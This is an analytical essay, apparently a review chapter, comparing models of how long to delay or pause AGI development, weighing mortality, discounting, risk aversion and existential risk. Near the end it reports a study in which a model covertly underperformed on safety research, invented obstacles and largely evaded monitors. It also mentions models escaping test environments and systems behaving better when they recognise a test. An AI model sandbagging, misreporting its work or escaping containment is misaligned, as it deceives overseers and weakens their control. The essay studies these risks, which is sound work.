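The most basic objection is that nobody suffers by never existing, including the 10²⁹ people supposedly lost with each second of delay. Bostrom explains in a note to the 2003 paper that most of our actions can't make future people better or worse off either. Whatever we do changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people are born. But the same reasoning would excuse a generation that ruined the climate, since the people who inherited it would otherwise not have existed. That makes it hard to ignore future people altogether.

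Calculations that use very large numbers can also justify almost anything. In a later paper, Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at more than 100 million human lives. In 2016, Häggström was uneasy about politicians taking this literally. A leader who did so could sacrifice millions of living people for a change in risk that nobody could measure. This is a good reason not to use the calculation to guide policy, though the objection is weaker when the reduction in risk is a whole percentage point.

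Hendrycks (2026), in *Suicidal Compassion*, fears instead that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. The 2003 paper allows this reasoning, because it defines an existential catastrophe by what happens to intelligent life that originated on Earth, and AIs could qualify. If the AIs were happy and numerous enough, replacing humanity with them might not count as a loss. The impersonal view therefore supports caution about AI only if a future without humans would be much worse than one with them. A defender of impartiality can reply that an unwelcome conclusion doesn't refute the principle, since slave owners also found its conclusions unwelcome.

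A person can give future people much less weight than people alive today and still put safety first. If each life in a future century counts a thousandth as much as a life today, and the population stays the same for a million years, future people together would still count ten times as much as everyone now alive.

### Who pays for waiting and who pays for haste

Even among people now alive, interests conflict. The rough figures for a rich country are:

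| | At age 80 | At age 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of dying during a five-year delay | 30% | 0.3% |
| Years of ordinary life lost if AI kills everyone | 9 | 60 |

Suppose that five years of safety work would eliminate the risk from AI. An 80-year-old who only wanted to survive long enough to benefit from AGI should prefer to launch it now, unless the risk of catastrophe were above 30%. For a 20-year-old, the limit is 0.3%. Many old people would choose differently because they care about their grandchildren. Bostrom answers that the young also love their parents and grandparents, so these feelings may roughly cancel out.

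Bostrom thinks that people who are sick, poor or miserable should also prefer general AI to arrive earlier, since they have less to lose and more to gain. Many ethicists hold that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom combines these two points into an argument for going faster than a calculation that treats everyone equally would recommend. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in poor countries than in the richest ones, which leaves people there less time to wait. Poor countries also have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that this doesn't make up for the difference.

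The argument depends on who counts as worse off. Bostrom rejects what he calls the "full cup" view, that a life is more or less complete at about 70 and so the young have the stronger claim to more years. He argues that old age seems unappealing mainly because of illness and loneliness, which AGI might cure. He also cites a study in which more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't settle whether an 80-year-old's claim to more years is as strong as a child's.

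Bostrom judges who is worse off by how people's lives would go without AGI. If we judge instead by how their lives would go if a catastrophe happened, the worst off are the children it kills, who would have lived only a few years. A prioritarian who gives their deaths extra weight has a reason to go slower.

The poor may also gain less from an early AGI than Bostrom's argument suggests. Doctors in rich countries began using combination treatments for HIV in 1996, but these took most of a decade to reach many patients in Africa. If high prices and weak health systems delayed medicines developed by AGI in the same way, fixing those problems could save more poor people than getting AGI a year earlier.

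Häggström mainly objects that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. Unlike a patient who can refuse surgery, these people can't opt out of a superintelligence. Häggström would require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and guesses that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in return for a chance to live to 1,000. That guess may be wrong, especially about people who are already dying. But if those with the most to gain from haste want it, asking them would strengthen Bostrom's case.

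## How long a delay would be worth it?

In Bostrom's models, the best delay is usually between zero and about 15 years if only people alive today count. A more realistic death rate lengthens many of these delays, and putting humanity's survival first can extend them to several decades. Nobody knows how risky AGI would be today or how fast safety research is lowering that risk, so these figures are not forecasts. The models are mainly useful for working out which disagreements change the best delay, and by how much.

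### Now or never

The 97% limit in Bostrom's simplest model comes from comparing the 40 years people have left on average with the 1,400 they could expect after a successful launch. Let x be the probability that launching now kills everyone. Launching gives the longer expected life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97.1%.

For the general version, let m₀ be the yearly risk of dying before AGI and m₁ the yearly risk after a successful launch. If such a risk never changes, life expectancy is 1/m, so 40 years corresponds to a risk of 2.5% a year and 1,400 years to about 0.07%. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching now is better than never launching if

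x < 1 − (q₀m₁)/(q₁m₀)

| Life expectancy after AGI | Life equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The limit on acceptable risk in the top row is so high because it is based on AGI defeating ageing. If AGI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would drop to a third, unless those years were also much better than the ones people have now.

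In practice, a developer can launch later, when the risk is lower, instead of choosing between launching now and never launching. So even a risk far below these limits can be a good reason to wait.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose that safety work lowers the catastrophe probability at a relative rate of k a year. If it starts at p₀, then after t years it is

p(t) = p₀e^(−kt)

Here k plays the part that λ played in Tan's formula, except that Tan started from certain failure and Bostrom lets the starting risk be anything. If the launch comes after t years, someone alive today can expect to live for

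E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

years. The first part is ordinary life before the launch. The second part is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1/m₁ years that follow.

At the best moment to launch, waiting slightly longer makes no difference. Setting the derivative of E to zero and simplifying gives

m₁ + kp = m₀(1 − p)

The left side is the gain from another year of waiting. It consists of a year of ordinary life, which is a fraction m₁ of the long life after AGI, and a reduction of kp in the risk. The right side is the loss, which is the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for p gives the risk at which to launch:

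p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + k)

The wait is then ln(p₀/p*)/k years. If the starting risk is already below p*, it is best to launch at once.

If the starting risk is 50% and k = 0.1, waiting one year lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points. Everyone also faces a 2.5% chance of dying during that year, but in half of those cases the launch would have killed them anyway, so the loss from waiting is 1.25 points and the delay is clearly worth it. After 9.5 years, the risk is down to 19%. Another year would lower it by only 1.9 points, and the loss from waiting has risen to about the same amount.

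| k | Fall in risk per year | Risk at which to launch | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None |
| 0.03 | 3% | 44% | 4.1 years |
| 0.08 | 8% | 23% | 9.6 years |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 4.8 years |
| 1 | 63% | 2.4% | 3.0 years |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.9 years |

The best wait is short when safety progress is either very slow or very fast. When progress is slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe by less than it adds to the risk of dying from ordinary causes. With a 50% starting risk, this is true whenever the rate of progress, k, is below about 0.024, and people do best to launch while they are still alive to benefit. When progress is fast, most of the risk disappears in the first few years, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits are at intermediate rates. Although the wait is short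 in both the slow and fast cases, people face a 50% chance of catastrophe at launch when k = 0.01, compared with 1% when k = 2.

Since the wait has a peak, the formula also gives an upper limit for each starting risk, whatever the rate of safety progress turns out to be:

| Starting risk | Longest wait that could be best |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 2 months |
| 5% | 9 months |
| 20% | 3.3 years |
| 50% | 9.6 years |
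| 80% | 20 years |

This is useful because nobody has managed to measure k, the safety productivity. Two people who disagree completely about k should still agree that a delay of several years is too long, if they both put the risk at 5% and accept the rest of the model.

### How many people die in the meantime

Bostrom's model also uses a death rate that is much too high for short waits. The rate of 2.5% a year comes from dividing one by the average of 40 remaining years, but most people are young or middle-aged, and most of their deaths are decades away. The 62 million deaths a year are under 0.8% of the world's population, less than a third of Bostrom's rate. Over a wait of 9.5 years, 21% of people now alive would die at his rate, compared with about 7% at the present one.

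The rule for when to launch still works if mortality changes over time, as long as m₀ is the death rate around the time of the launch. Among people now alive, that rate will rise as they age, to roughly 1% a year over the next two decades. With m₀ at 1% and k at 0.1, the risk at which to launch falls from 19% to 8%. The best wait grows from 9.5 years to about 18 if the risk starts at 50%, and from less than four months to more than eight years if it starts at 20%.

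So even on the view that only existing people count, Bostrom's conclusion that the best delays are mostly modest depends heavily on a simplification. The simplification doesn't affect the go/no-go limits, which depend only on how long people live on average and not on when they die.

### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds other things that people care about. The waits in the next table are probably too short, because they all use the 2.5% death rate, but the differences between the rows are still informative. (The forum version of the paper has the full tables. One entry in its basic table is wrong: with a 95% starting risk that falls by 1% a year, the best wait is 31.4 years and not 14.3, as a commenter found by rerunning the model.)

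| What counts | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 1% a year | 80% risk, falling 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | No wait | 14.3 years |
| The same, with later years discounted by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| The same, with life twice as good after AGI | No wait | 6.7 years | No wait | 27.1 years |
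| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |

Discounting means caring less about something because it comes later. It makes waiting more attractive here because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At 3% a year they are worth only about 33 years of life now, while the 40 years people already have are worth 18. The go/no-go limit falls from 97% to 44%. With a discount rate of ρ, the risk at which to launch becomes

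p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + k)

A rate of 3% implies a lot of impatience about one's own life. At that rate, a 20-year-old would care less than a third as much about a year at 60 as about the present one. The top row is more relevant for anyone who finds that irrational.

The prospect of a better life after AGI gives people a reason to launch sooner, and it can reverse the effect of impatience. With a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 to 12.5 years if life stays equally good. If life after AGI is twice as good, the same change shortens the wait from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because an impatient person also dislikes waiting for the improvement.

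A better future after AGI justifies launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if life after AGI were infinitely good, someone with a 3% discount rate shouldn't launch while the risk is above 34% and falling by 10% a year. When the benefit is that large, only the chance of getting it matters, and at that rate of progress a year of safety work raises the chance by more than a year of ordinary deaths lowers it.

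Risk aversion has the opposite effect. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. To model this, he gives x years of life a value of x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), so that each further year adds less than the one before, and sets γ at 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics. Someone with this γ would narrowly turn down the coin flip, but would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining life. Many people would surely want much better odds. The estimates also come from research on ordinary lifespans. Nobody has data on how people value lives lasting centuries, and evidence either way would be hard to find. Bostrom's finding that substantial risk aversion doesn't radically change the results therefore holds only for the fairly mild range he tried, with γ from 0.15 to 0.35.

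### If the gain is wealth

Risk aversion matters much more when AI brings money instead of longer life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how long people should keep using AI if it makes consumption grow by 10% a year but each year of use carries a 1% risk of human extinction.

The answer depends on how much a year of life is worth compared with a year's consumption. In the United States, a typical estimate for a year of life is $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000, so the ratio v is about 6. Another year of AI brings a gain of g, the growth rate, and an expected loss of δ × v, where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. People should therefore continue until

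v = g/δ

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, people should stop when v, the value of staying alive relative to extra consumption, reaches 10. As people get richer, v rises because an extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters just as much. How fast v rises depends on γ, which in this model measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

| γ | Years of AI-driven growth | Increase in consumption | Chance of extinction |
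| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5. That is below 6, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, whichever γ is right. Jones acknowledges that the 1% and 2% figures are made up. A small change in a number nobody knows can therefore reduce the recommended period of AI use from four decades to none.

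When γ is 2 or more, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make a person's life. With γ = 2, the average American has already reached six sevenths of that ceiling, so for them even unlimited wealth would justify a one-off extinction risk of at most 14%, far below Bostrom's 97%. Poorer people are further from the ceiling and have more reason to accept the risk. Someone who consumes half the American average would want about five years of AI-driven growth even at a 2% yearly risk.

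Jones makes an exception for AI that lengthens life, because extra years don't lose value the way extra dollars do and can be weighed directly against the years a catastrophe would take away. So although their headline results look very different, Jones and Bostrom largely agree that large risks can be worth taking for much longer lives but, for most people in rich countries, not for more money.

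In Jones's basic model, the danger never falls, so waiting for safety research can't help. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include safety progress during a pause. A coding error affected the first results on pauses. In the results from the corrected code, dated August 2025, some pause is best in certain cases.

### Objections to maximising expected life

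The go/no-go model treats a 97% chance that everyone dies like killing 97% of people outright. A commenter under Bostrom's forum post argues that the gamble is worse for anyone who cares even slightly about future generations. If 3% of people survived, about 240 million, they could have children and rebuild, which would be impossible if everyone died. Someone who finds the killing monstrous should therefore reject the gamble as well.

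Bostrom replies that the simplest model only shows when a launch raises life expectancy, and was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. He adds that killing people may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, and that the killing would leave the survivors and the dead with extremely unequal lives. The commenter answers that the later models have the same problem with smaller numbers. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk reaches 32%.

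The distinction between killing and allowing progress makes sense for ordinary technologies, which cause some deaths as a side effect. It helps much less for general AI, because a developer who launches despite believing there is a 32% chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing something to happen.

Häggström objects that the models measure how long and how well people live but mostly leave out what they want. A defender could reply that people are confused about their own interests and would welcome the gamble if they thought it through, but Häggström considers that paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he does reject imposing a 95% chance that AI kills everyone in order to give people radically longer lives. The 95% figure is an extreme case, because at that risk an immediate launch is best in Bostrom's basic model only if safety research achieves nothing. If the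 risk instead falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 15.5 years and the risk at launch is about 19%, though Häggström's objection still applies at that level.

Bostrom answers similar criticism on the forum by saying that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He treats it as one member of a "moral parliament", in which several moral views share a decision, and thinks it is worth knowing what each one implies for that decision. He also argues that governments act more as if they serve their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. His critics point out that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Both points seem fair, since governments give future people some weight but not much.

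Other objections concern what the models leave out:

- A failed launch counts as death, but it could be worse than that. One commenter fears that a few powerful people might use AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If failure were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the go/no-go limit would fall from 97% to 49%.
- Failure could also be milder than the models assume. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, in which case people could tolerate a higher probability of misalignment.
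- Waiting would cost less if people who die could return. Several commenters ask about cryonics, which means freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agrees that progress in cryonics would lengthen the best delay. He thinks there is a decent chance that today's methods already work well enough, but hardly anyone uses them.

If a model gives an optimal wait of three years today, running it again next year will give two years, because the risk will have fallen while the risk level at which to launch stays the same. One criticism on the forum mistakenly claims that the model would give another three years each time, so the launch would never come. A delay can still go on forever for political reasons. Bostrom mentions that if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait.

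### If humanity's survival counts

Even a little concern for future generations changes the results a great deal. One commenter reran Bostrom's basic timing model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the purely self-interested choice is to wait 8 months, which gives a life expectancy of 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that still leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years. In that time, the chance that humanity ends with the launch falls from about 19% to 6%. None of the cases in Bostrom's basic table called for an immediate launch any more, and the launch always came at least four years later. (Some of those cases have no safety progress, where the sacrifice would achieve nothing.)

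The result is so different because expected lifespan changes slowly near its maximum, so people alive today lose fairly little if the launch comes ten years too late. Launching ten years too early could mean that future people never exist.

If humanity's survival is all that matters, the price of waiting is no longer the deaths of individuals. It is the chance that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys humanity before a superintelligence can help prevent it. Damon Binder built a model of this choice in 2021, which Bostrom describes as a minimalist one. Let h be the yearly probability of such a disaster. The chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch is

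e^(−ht) × (1 − p₀e^(−kt))

which is highest when the risk from launching has fallen to

p* = h/(h + k)

This is nearly the same as Bostrom's rule. The main difference is that an average person's yearly chance of dying, m₀, gives way to humanity's. With k = 0.1 and a starting risk of 50%, that makes an enormous difference:

| Whose survival counts | Yearly danger from other causes | Risk at which to launch | Best wait |
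| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The average person, with Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| A country that fears destruction in a war | 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| Humanity | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Humanity, in a safer world | 0.01% | 0.1% | 62 years |

Suppose a new safety technique lowers the risk from 12% to 8%. The country in the second row now has reason to launch, although humanity as a whole would do better to wait until the risk is 1%. Sharing a safety technique can therefore make a catastrophe more likely, if it makes a dangerous launch just safe enough for somebody to attempt.

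In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom concluded that one percentage point of extra safety was worth millions of years of delay. He counted only the share of the future that a delay uses up. If other dangers could also destroy humanity during the wait, a percentage point justifies a far shorter delay. At an annual risk of h = 0.1%, ten years of waiting add about one percentage point of extinction risk, which cancels the gain in safety.

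*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes similarly, without a formula like this, that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all the others. For this to hold, the risk from AI must also fall during the delay. If it stayed at 50% however long people waited, waiting would only add the other risks. The paper mentions that war could raise the risk from AI over time, while improvements in human intelligence could lower it.

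Economic growth can also make humanity safer, which is an argument against some kinds of delay. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed a model of this in 2020 and later developed it with Philip Trammell. As Jones describes the original version, existential risk rises with total consumption and falls with spending on safety. A richer society is willing to spend more on safety, for the same reason that v rises in Jones's model. Humanity may therefore be in a "time of perils", advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to protect itself properly. Faster growth could raise the danger in the short run and still improve humanity's odds of survival by ending this period sooner.

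Suppose the time of perils lasts 100 years at a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction. The total risk is about 18%. If faster growth cut the period to 50 years but raised the yearly risk to 0.3%, the total would be about 14%.

Aschenbrenner's argument works for dangers that build up year by year, like the risk of nuclear war. But much of the danger from a misaligned superintelligence comes from a single event, its launch. Launching sooner doesn't shorten people's exposure to that danger, and it leaves less time to make the launch safe. The argument is therefore stronger against slowing the whole economy than against delaying AGI.

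## When should the delay come, and what must be done with it?

Calculations of the best delay have so far assumed that safety research progresses at a steady rate, but a year of it probably achieves more at some stages than at others. Researchers can learn little from models that are too weak, and a model that is too strong may escape while they study it. Bostrom would develop AGI quickly and pause just before deploying it. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, finds that the pause should usually come much earlier. They disagree mainly about how dangerous a powerful model is before release.

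### A pause at the end

Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until a system with AGI's abilities exists. Phase 2 is any deliberate pause between then and large-scale deployment. During Phase 1, safety researchers have to work on weaker predecessors and guess which methods will carry over. During Phase 2 they can study the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own research. Bostrom expects this to bring a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns:

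| Stage of Phase 2 | Length | Safety progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2a | Weeks to months | Very rapid |
| 2b | About a year | Fast |
| 2c | Several years | Similar to Phase 1 |
| 2d | Indefinite | Very slow |

Suppose the risk is 30% when the system is ready. Safety work halves it in the first three months, halves it again over the next year, and then lowers it by only 5% a year. With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, the best time to launch is after 15 months, when the risk is 7.5%. The best wait would be the same for any starting risk above about 14%, because it depends on when the fast progress ends. If the company instead stopped for 15 months during Phase 1, when safety work lowered the risk by 5% a year, the risk would fall only from 30% to 28%.

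In many of Bostrom's scenarios it is therefore best to speed up Phase 1 and then pause for some months or a few years. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when pausing would help.

This advice depends on the pause happening. In the example, another year of Phase 1 would lower the final risk by about 0.4 percentage points if the 15-month pause is certain to follow. The loss from ordinary deaths is larger than this gain, even at a more realistic death rate of 1%. But if competition forces the company to launch as soon as the system is ready, the extra year lowers the risk by 1.5 points and is worth having. Anyone who doubts that companies will pause at the end therefore has a reason to want some of the delay earlier.

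A company can also use a pause to test its system and base the launch date on the results. In Bostrom's model, the system's initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Each time safety work has cut the risk by a fifth, the company runs a test, which a system with risk r fails with probability r. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass then lowers the estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%. The company launches early if its system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing. Such tests can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one, and they would be much less useful if the system behaved better whenever it recognised a test.

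### Danger while waiting

In Bostrom's model, the AI itself can't cause a catastrophe until its launch. Gan drops this assumption. Gan's model covers what the AI Futures Project calls the takeoff period, which runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Humans could irreversibly lose control of AI in any of those months, and the danger has two sources:

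- State hazard is the danger per month of having a model of a given capability. The longer the model is in use, the more chances it has to act against its developers' intentions.
- Step hazard is the danger per gain in capability, which comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far the frontier moves and not on how fast.

Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers both in the same proportion. The hazard in a given month is

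(a + b × v) × e^(−S)

where a is the state hazard, b the step hazard per unit of capability, v the capability gained that month, and S the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

Suppose a lab wants to gain one unit of capability, with a at 0.02 and b at 0.12. If it takes six months and learns nothing about safety, the total hazard is 6 × 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.24, giving a 21% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^−0.24). If it takes a year and still learns nothing, the total is 0.36 and the chance rises to 30%, because the lab takes the same steps but spends six more months with dangerous models. Slowing down helps only if the lab uses the time to learn about safety. If that knowledge halved the hazard throughout the year, the total would be 0.18 and the chance 16%.

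### Is there enough time?

Gan imagines a regulator who wants to promise two things. The monthly hazard must never exceed a ceiling, and no level of capability may arrive more than a year late, since a rival could then overtake. In Gan's main example:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard is 2.82 a month. (It can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At that rate, a catastrophe would take about 11 days on average.)
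2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. The hazard is 57 times higher, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
3. If the lab puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole job takes 17.2 months.
4. The lab has 30 months, made up of the 18 months that development takes at full speed and the year of permitted delay.

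All-out safety research uses 20 times the usual compute, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so the lab learns only 2.7 times as fast. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months of it would be too little, and no plan would allow both promises to be kept.

The lab also needs compute to develop its models, and growth in compute helps here. At full speed, it spends 50% of its compute on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers, and its compute doubles every six months. If it spends the first year entirely on safety research, it then has four times as much compute, so 12.5% of the new total equals the 50% it would have used for capability research a year earlier. With that share it can repeat its original development path one year late and put the other 87.5% into safety. Gan calls this "learn-then-replay". It keeps both promises if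 safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. Between 57% and 69%, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

The plan leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe if research is as productive as assumed, compared with 75% in Gan's full-speed scenario under the same assumption. If research is 69% as productive, the plan leaves an 8% chance.

The drawback is that customers get nothing for 30 months. Over five years they lose only 13% of the value of the service, because compute and the models keep improving and most of the value comes near the end. A regulator who could be sure that research was as productive as assumed could choose a plan with a smaller loss. The lab would study safety for 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its compute. Customers would lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and an 8% risk would remain.

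Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling whatever the lab does. But a company with no customers for two and a half years is unlikely to keep doubling its compute unless a government or very patient investors pay for the chips. This also makes the cheaper plan more plausible.

### Where the numbers come from

Gan's inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the one-year lead come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. In the same example, a system of government risk limits cuts the chance of catastrophe to about 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a year's pause and works backwards to infer that a month of safety research at the usual 5% of compute would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

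That amounts to 64% a year, far more than the 10% a year in many of Bostrom's examples. With all compute devoted to safety, it is 94%. Much of the plan's success comes from this optimistic assumption.

The starting risk matters just as much. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates are 5–10%. If full speed carried a 10% risk, with the same ceiling and research productivity, the final model's hazard would be about 4.4 times the ceiling instead of 57 times, and about six months of all-out safety research would be enough.

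### Early or late?

For a short pause at any point in the takeoff period, Gan compares what the lab learns with the danger of standing still:

value of a month = knowledge gained × hazard still ahead − state hazard of the current model

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 72%. The value falls as development continues and turns negative shortly before month 16. By then the current model is itself dangerous, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

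Stronger models might make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. Early knowledge might also lose its value when applied to later models. Gan tests both possibilities for a 12-month pause in which the compute for capability research goes to safety:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk with the best start |
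| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | Month 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | Month 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when research becomes more productive and early knowledge also fades. Even then, the best pause starts before the lab has covered a fifth of the capability range, because progress is slow at first and very fast at the end.

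Gan and Bostrom disagree partly because they use different figures for how much productivity rises. Gan tries a threefold increase, whereas in the example of Bostrom's model above, safety progress becomes more than fifty times faster once the system exists. If the increase is anything like that large, a later pause could be the better choice in Gan's model too.

Bostrom's windfall also requires a company to be able to keep a finished system safely in the laboratory. The models that escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026 were much weaker than AGI, and some still broke into real systems. Until companies can reliably contain their present models, it seems unwise to plan on doing all the important safety work with a far stronger one.

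The two disagree less than they seem to about pauses in the near future. Gan's "early" pause starts when AI can fully automate software engineering, and the model doesn't cover any earlier pause.

### What the time is for

Gan also compares several rules, one of which causes no delay, and adjusts each of the others to delay development by up to a year. The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75% in both columns.

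| Rule | Risk with Gan's assumed productivity | Risk if research is a quarter as productive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum shares of compute for safety and customers, which slow capability research throughout | 16% | 60% |
| A year's pause, with research compute going to safety | 20% | 54% |
| More compute for safety at customers' expense, with no delay | 46% | 68% |
| A year's pause, with all compute going to customers | 63% | 69% |
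| A ceiling on monthly hazard | 65% | Over 99% |
| Using only older models for AI research | 68% | 87% |

How a lab uses its compute can matter more than whether it pauses. Moving compute from customers to safety research, without any delay, does more good than a year's pause in which the lab only serves customers.

The ceiling and the restriction to older models do badly because they slow the lab mostly near the end, when each extra month is most dangerous. When research is weak, both make a catastrophe more likely than going at full speed does. A monthly ceiling can also leave the total risk high, since a hazard of 0.0492 a month over 30 months still allows a 77% chance of catastrophe.

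### How productive is safety research?

Gan notes that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard of catastrophe. Researchers have measured progress on smaller problems. Niu and colleagues' training method reduced the success rate of harmful requests to one small model by nearly five halvings. But teaching a small model to refuse requests is very different from keeping control of a system that outperforms human experts, and there is no accepted way to convert progress on the first into progress on the second. Amodei's view that current models make safety research far more productive than in 2023 is plausible, but he gives no figure for the gain.

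*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) gives a reason to be less optimistic. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. Staff saw the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no such gap.

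Bostrom and Amodei both hope that AI will speed up safety research. But if a lab relied on a model that did 10 units of safety work when it could have done 16, its research would be about 63% as productive as expected. In Gan's example, that falls in the range where nobody knows whether the lab could keep both promises. This is only an illustration, because completing coding tasks is not the same as reducing hazard.

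The secrecy may do more harm than the lost work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour, and a company that doesn't notice the shortfall will think its system is safer than it is and may launch too soon. OpenAI found that the shortfall was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The problem may therefore be smaller in less troubling safety work. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI hasn't found the exact cause.

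Better measurements would be very valuable. In Gan's example, the loss to customers falls from 13% to 4.1% if evidence raises the lowest plausible productivity from 69% to 100% of the assumed value.

### Waiting in order to learn

A delay can be useful even without safety research if time alone reveals whether a technology is dangerous. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. In the model, the technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. If the disaster comes, half of the industries that have switched can't switch back.

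Every year without a disaster makes one less likely. The probability falls from 20% to 8% after 20 years without one, and to 3% after 40. It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, starting with the industries where it could do the least harm.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, full adoption should take about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8%. In the faster-growth case, the first industries switch sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous ones wait longer. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth also means greater potential damage. And when the technology's future benefits are enormous, a short delay gives up only a small share of them.

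These figures concern the adoption of AI, so they support delaying release more than delaying capabilities. They also depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by saying that people can recognise many misuses before adoption is widespread. Gans (2024) re-examines their case for delay and finds that if regulators learn about harms mainly by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally better, especially when adoption is easy to reverse.

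Loss of control is among the risks least suited to learning from use, because it may be impossible to reverse. A long period without incidents is also weak evidence of safety if the danger appears only above some level of capability.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning by waiting with learning by doing. They assume that a company may know more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. Under these assumptions, the best policy against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up a technology in each period and changes as evidence comes in. The company may always go slower, because it is more willing to take risks than society is, so anything that makes it hold back is reason enough for society to want the same. The regulator also has no incentive to abandon this policy later. A fixed-length pause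 lacks that advantage, because if good news arrives in month 2 of a 12-month pause, everyone will want to end it.

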